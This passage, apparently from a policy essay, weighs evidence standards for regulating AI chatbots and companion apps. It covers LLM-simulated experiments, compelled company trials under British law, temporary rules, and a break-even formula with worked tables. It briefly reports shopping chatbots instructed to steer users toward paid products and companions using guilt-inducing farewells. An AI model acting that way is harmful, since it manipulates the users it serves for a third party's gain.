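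Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, are more positive about simulation. In three foreign-policy experiments, their simulated participants got the direction of the effects right but could misjudge the size. The researchers recommend using simulations to decide which treatments to test on people. Those experiments date from 2022, so their results may have been in the models' training data, which would be impossible for a remedy nobody has tried.

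The most demanding test so far concerns real behavior. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o and four models whose weights anyone can download to simulate two field experiments that promoted COVID-19 vaccination, one in Sweden and one in rural Ghana. Before any training on the trials, the models' estimates of the vaccination rate were wrong by up to 75 percentage points.

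The researchers then trained the four downloadable models on records from eight other vaccination experiments and six surveys. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 points among the participants set aside to check the forecasts. The four models predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. GPT-4o, which had no such training, predicted 4.2, but it came out after the trial's results, which may have been in its training data.

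Training the models on a pilot made up of a fifth of the real participants made the simulated vaccination rates look right, but the simulated effects mostly reproduced the pilot's errors. The Swedish pilot estimated the effect of the payment at 1.6 percentage points, and the models trained on it alone predicted 1.6 to 2.8. Predicting that no treatment had any effect was about as accurate as using the models.

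An LLM simulation that reproduces how many people buy insurance could easily mislead a regulator, because it seems to capture how customers behave. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) states the objection in its title. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) explains that a simulated experiment measures the effect on the model's answers, which need not match the effect on people. It adds that the model may miss the feature under test if the researcher hides the experiment's design, and may overreact if she reveals it.

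GPT-4o dates from 2024, so Batistoni and colleagues' results don't establish what the best models of late 2026 can do. Newer models may predict better, but their training data will also include more published trials, which makes good forecasts of past experiments less convincing. A regulator would learn more by having a model forecast the regulator's next ten trials and comparing those forecasts with the results.

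A safer use keeps the human participants and adds the model's predictions to the analysis. Researchers adjust for each participant's predicted outcome, as they would for age or income, to remove some of the noise. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) describes a method in which bad predictions cannot bias the estimated effect, because the estimate still relies on random assignment. The gain in precision may be small. In the Swedish trial, it was equivalent to adding at most 15% more participants, about 250 people, and an ordinary regression on four survey questions did nearly as well.

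### Experiments run by the companies

A company can test its current product on its real customers. Detecting a change from 50% to 51% takes about 78,400 people, and a chatbot with a million daily users would reach that number in about two hours if they arrived evenly through the day. The company would still have to wait to measure outcomes such as regret or dependence.

The company also chooses what to test, which outcome to count and what to publish. TikTok's tests of its time limit, for example, became public only by accident. A regulator could accept company experiments as evidence if the company registered each one beforehand, including its main outcome, and let outside researchers analyze the raw data. Without registration, a company could repeat a test until it got the result it wanted. If a design is harmful and each trial has 80% power, the chance that at least one of three independent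 trials shows no significant harm is 49% (1 − 0.8³).

### Legal powers to compel tests

Britain has gone furthest in making companies run tests. Since 1 January 2025, section 69 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* has let the Competition and Markets Authority require a firm to generate information, including by varying its usual conduct for some or all users or by performing a specified test.

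The CMA's *Digital Markets Competition Regime Guidance* gives field trials of algorithms and tests of different ways of presenting choices as examples of what the CMA can order a firm to run. The CMA says it will consider the value of the evidence, whether the firm can run the test reliably, and the cost to both sides. It expects to send the firm a draft for discussion before issuing an order. If the firm disobeys or supplies misleading results, the CMA can fine it and can then send staff to supervise the test. The CMA can also require the firm to name a senior manager who is personally liable for some failures.

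The CMA's power to require trials solves the problem the FCA faced when no card company would hide the minimum payment. Amazon, responding to the draft guidance, called the powers "unprecedented". CCIA (2025), a trade association for technology companies, wants the CMA to hold trials only after fully considering the risks, including those to privacy, security and trust. That is reasonable because testing a weaker safeguard could hurt customers.

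The power's narrow scope is a bigger limit than these objections. The CMA can use it only for its digital markets functions, which mainly concern firms with "strategic market status", meaning great and lasting market power in a digital activity. A small companion app would be an unlikely target, even if it were risky. The CMA also has to know which test to ask for, and a firm's engineers will understand the product better than the officials who draft the test.

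### Temporary rules with built-in trials

A legislature could instead make a rule that expires unless a trial supports renewing it. British law already allows part of this. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can order trials of information remedies and can change an ineffective remedy for up to ten years after a market investigation, according to the law firm Freshfields (2025). The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, urges the CMA to define success in advance and use experiments to find rules that fail.

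For companion apps, the rule could last two years. In the first year, a randomly chosen half of each service's users would get a version without memory of past conversations, and in the second year everyone would. Randomizing whole services would be simpler to enforce but could give misleading results. The Ghanaian vaccination trial assigned whole villages, and its pilot had only ten or eleven per group. In the pilot, a larger cash payment appeared to lower vaccination by 6.9 points, but in the rest of the trial it appeared to raise it by 11.2. A market with a dozen companion apps would also have too few services for a reliable comparison.

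Companies may try to outlast a temporary rule. They could comply minimally, as the British lender that stopped its trial after a week might have done, and then cite the disappointing result. An expiry date also helps whoever benefits from inaction, because a busy parliament may let the rule lapse. A law could reduce both risks by having the regulator design the tested version and keeping the rule in force until the results are published.

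### The case for acting before the evidence is complete

Legislators can write rules that don't need a new experiment for each product. A general duty, such as the FCA's Consumer Duty, applies to a chatbot released tomorrow. The Digital Fairness Act's ban on manipulative interfaces would work the same way, and the Commission could extend the blacklist by delegated act when new designs appear. Sibony and colleagues also list an article banning any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new rules. Such a ban would help when companies replace a banned design with a similar one.

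Delay would also cost about €1.1 billion a month, based on the impact assessment's estimate of €13.7 billion a year, which Domínguez de Olazábal cites. This monthly figure is as uncertain as the annual estimate it comes from.

Consumer advocates also want companies to carry more of the burden of proof. BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) asks that businesses prove compliance once consumers signal possible misconduct. DSA Observatory (2026) argues for reversing the burden because unfair practices may be hidden in a service's architecture. The argument is strong for chatbots, since the company holds the instructions, the conversations and the test results. But if companies only had to show "no significant harm", their cheapest defense would be a small trial. They should instead have to show that any harm is smaller than a stated limit. This would reward large trials,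 because only they can rule out moderate harm. Small firms would struggle to pay for large trials, so a regulator might offer them a shared mock chatbot.

### The case against acting on thin evidence

Technology companies oppose new rules partly because they think existing EU law already addresses these harms. Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the Commission so, according to Goutbeek (2025), *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. They have an obvious interest in this position, and years of difficulty in proving unfairness case by case suggest that enforcement was weak.

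The stronger objections concern remedies. Most tested ideas fail and some backfire, so a rule written without a trial probably won't work as intended. If the rule covers everyone, as New York's does in requiring reminders for AI companion users, there is no comparison group, and its failure is hard to detect. Once companies have redesigned their products and officials have built careers around enforcing a rule, few people will want to repeal it.

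### A decision rule

The two cases turn on quantities that a regulator can estimate roughly. Let p be the chance that the harm is real, h the harm per month that the rule would prevent, net of the rule's costs, c the monthly cost of the rule if it proves needless, K the cost of undoing it, and T the months that a trial takes. A regulator that waits loses h a month for T months if the harm is real. One that acts first loses c a month, and then K, if it isn't. Acting first is better when:

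p × h × T > (1 − p) × (c × T + K)

With h = 10, c = 4, K = 20 and T = 12, in any unit of money:

| Chance that the harm is real | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of acting first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 72 | 27.2 | Act first |
| 0.2 | 24 | 54.4 | Wait |

The two sides are equal when p = (cT + K) / (hT + cT + K), which is 68/188, or 36%. If a quicker method cut the trial to three months, waiting would cost less and the break-even point would rise to 52%, making it easier to defend waiting for the results. If undoing the rule cost nothing, the break-even point would be 29% however long the trial took.

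The rule assumes that the remedy works. When that is uncertain, p should be the chance that the harm is real and the remedy reduces it. If there is a 90% chance that the harm is real and a 25% chance that the remedy works, the combined chance is about 23%, and the regulator should wait even though the harm is very likely real. The rule also assumes that the trial's result will be correct and will still apply when it arrives. If the result is likely to be out of date by then, there is less reason to wait.

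The figures below are rough judgements that show how the rule behaves with chatbots, not measurements.

| Possible rule | h | c | K | T | Break-even chance | Assumed chance | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban instructions that make a shopping chatbot favor paid products | 10 | 4 | 5 | 12 | 31% | 60% | Act first |
| Ban companion farewells that make users feel guilty | 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 12 | 8% | 40% | Act first |
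| Remove companions' memory for adults | 10 | 6 | 60 | 36 | 43% | 25% | Wait and test |
| Remove companions' memory for minors | 30 | 6 | 60 | 36 | 20% | 25% | Act first, narrowly |

For chatbot sales, the experiments show that the instruction causes the steering, and a shop can easily restore an instruction if the ban proves unnecessary. The main uncertainty is how many shops use such instructions, and a regulator could find out faster by requiring shops to disclose them than by running a trial. Banning guilt-inducing farewells requires little evidence because almost nobody would miss them.

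The rule on memory is harder to decide because many users value memory, and those whose companion forgets them may not recover what they lost. The result for minors depends on assuming that the harm to them is three times as great. If it were twice as great, the break-even chance would be 28% and the regulator should wait. Because the decision is so close, a trial that withdraws memory from a random half of the minors who already use a service would be worth more than a trial of any other rule in the table.
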